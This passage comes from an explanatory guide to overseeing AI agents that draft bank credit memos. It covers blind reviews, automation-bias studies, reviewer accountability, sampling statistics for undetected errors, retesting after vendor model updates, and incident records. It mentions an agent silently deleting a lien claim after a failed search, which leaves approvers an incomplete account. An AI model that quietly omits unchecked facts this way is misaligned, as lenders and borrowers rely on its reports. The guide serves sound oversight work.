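Errors about timing deserve extra attention because automatic checks may mark them as unverifiable rather than false. If a memo says the bakery "has opened a second shop" but the file ends before the supposed opening, nothing in the file contradicts the claim, yet the whole case for the loan might depend on it.

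#### Blind second reviews

A second reviewer is more useful if the first one's verdict stays hidden. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A colleague's wrong verdict may therefore mislead a second reviewer as easily as an AI's.

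Two blind reviews also give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 15 of those are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24. Together they found 23, so about one remains. Some errors are probably hard for anyone to find, which would make this estimate too low.

The officer can also record a view before reading the AI's draft. The pathologists did this, which let the researchers see when advice had changed a right answer into a wrong one. A credit officer could calculate coverage and write down the bakery's two main risks from the file before opening the memo. If the officer got 1.30 and the memo gives 1.45, somebody has to explain the difference. This takes time, so it may be practical only for larger loans or a random share of files.

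#### Citations and doubtful claims

Checking is faster when a citation opens the source at the right page and line. The analysts who tried FinGround could confirm such citations in seconds. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests making corrections just as easy. For instance, the officer could replace 1.45 with the recalculated 1.30 in one click. The software should not replace the figure on its own, because the recalculation may have used the wrong formula.

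Hiding an AI's uncertain output can reduce some errors by reviewers but increase others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test with clinicians on cases where the AI was inaccurate. They made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% with it. When the system withheld its uncertain predictions, accuracy rose to 55% and the rate of unnecessary treatment fell from 55% to 41%, but clinicians failed to treat more of the patients who needed it. The confidence intervals are wide, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

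If a lien search fails and the agent only deletes "there are no tax liens" from a credit memo, the approver may take the omission as good news or never think of liens. The memo should include the note "lien search failed; not checked".

#### Workload and accountability

The detector in the example raises about 5.6 flags per memo. If each flag takes five minutes to resolve, an officer who reviews ten memos a day will spend nearly five hours on flags, in addition to the time needed to assess the loans. A lender can use this calculation to limit how many memos each officer reviews per day, and should lower the limit if the detector starts to raise more false alarms.

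There is little direct evidence for such limits. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Incentives may matter as much as time pressure. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

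Lenders also need to check the work of their human reviewers. SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, published a summary of six experiments with more than 1,300 participants, including 160 service workers. People accepted faulty AI output mainly because nobody held them accountable for monitoring it. Overconfidence in AI and lack of technical skill mattered less. Lenders can create that accountability by auditing signed memos to examine how approvers reached their decisions, because signatures alone won't provide it.

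Coney also recommends rotating review work between teams, naming an "AI skeptic" each week and bringing in outside experts. These steps are sensible and cheap, though American Banker doesn't report any measurements of their effect.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it, and that developers and employers leave almost all the oversight to users. BMO presents Aura as a way to start with a structured draft "rather than a blank page". New underwriters who always start with a draft may not learn what a memo should contain, and so may not notice an omission. A bank could have each underwriter write a few memos a year without the agent, which would also give it human-written memos to compare with the agent's.

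### Monitoring after launch

Reviewers spend most of their time on flagged claims, so the lender has to check random samples of unflagged claims to learn what the detector misses. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a similar practice for automated credit card decisions, where people intervene at set thresholds for affordability or default risk, or check a sample of the algorithm's work. Teams also monitor how approval and decline rates vary between channels.

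The sample size depends on what the lender wants to prove. If it checks *n* claims and finds no errors, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Claims checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that makes mistakes can therefore still produce a sample of 300 with no errors. At a true error rate of 0.4%, this would happen about 30% of the time. One error in the sample would raise the upper limit on the estimated error rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

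The formula assumes claims are independent, so the lender should take one claim from each of 300 memos instead of all the claims from five. It also assumes the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below 2%. The lender can also measure the reviewer's catch rate by planting errors.

Some claims need more review than random sampling gives them. For example, a lender could check every coverage ratio between 1.20 and 1.30, where a small error can move a loan across the policy minimum of 1.25. It should report those results separately from the random sample, because a sample that concentrates on risky claims will overstate the overall error rate.

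The lender can also track the share of claims the detector flags, at no extra cost. In the example, this share is 9.4%. With 100 memos a month, or 6,000 claims, chance would usually move it by less than one percentage point, or somewhat more if errors cluster. A jump to 12% would mean something had changed. The agent may have become worse, the lender may have started lending to a new kind of business, or the detector may have changed.

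#### When the vendor changes the model

TD uses its own models, open-source models and models from vendors such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to American Banker. Any bank with such a mix can expect frequent model updates. Its examiners may ask what it did after each update, and the average error rate may not reveal the damage an update caused.

Suppose a lender runs its agent on 200 test files before and after an update.

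| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 166 | 14 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, with 14 new failures and 4 fixes. McNemar's test for paired applications gives (14 − 4)² ÷ 18 = 5.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 14 new failures are the most useful result, and somebody should read them all. If ten involve scanned tax returns, the bank can keep the old version for those files or send them to staff until the vendor fixes the problem. If the update had broken 12 files and fixed 12 others, accuracy would have stayed at 90%, and the bank could have found the change only by comparing results file by file.

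The detectors need the same retest. A verifier's threshold is set for the errors of the model that produced the calibration sample, and a new agent may make subtler ones. If the verifier also runs on a vendor's model, an update can change its recall while the agent stays the same. A vendor may also change a model without notice, so a small set of test files is worth running every day. The bank should keep these files out of the prompts and examples it uses to improve the agent, or the test will gradually become too easy.

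#### Incident records

When a false statement gets past the analyst, the lender should record the statement, the correct fact, every check the memo passed, the people who reviewed the memo, and anyone outside the bank who received it. The lender should also record near misses that the approver caught, because the failures that cause harm are too few on their own to reveal a pattern.

The form needs categories for more than wrong numbers. In the live chatbot test analysed by Cho and colleagues, wrong numbers made up only about a tenth of the hallucinations that experts confirmed, so a form that asked only for "the wrong figure and the right figure" would have had no place to record most of them.

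The bank should also use the record to look for other cases with the same cause. Suppose the bakery's lien claim had reached the approver, the bank had made the loan, and a tax lien had then turned up. The bank would need to do more than correct the bakery's file. Because the trace records the timeout, a program can search every other trace for lien searches that failed and were never repeated, then list the loans the bank approved in reliance on them.
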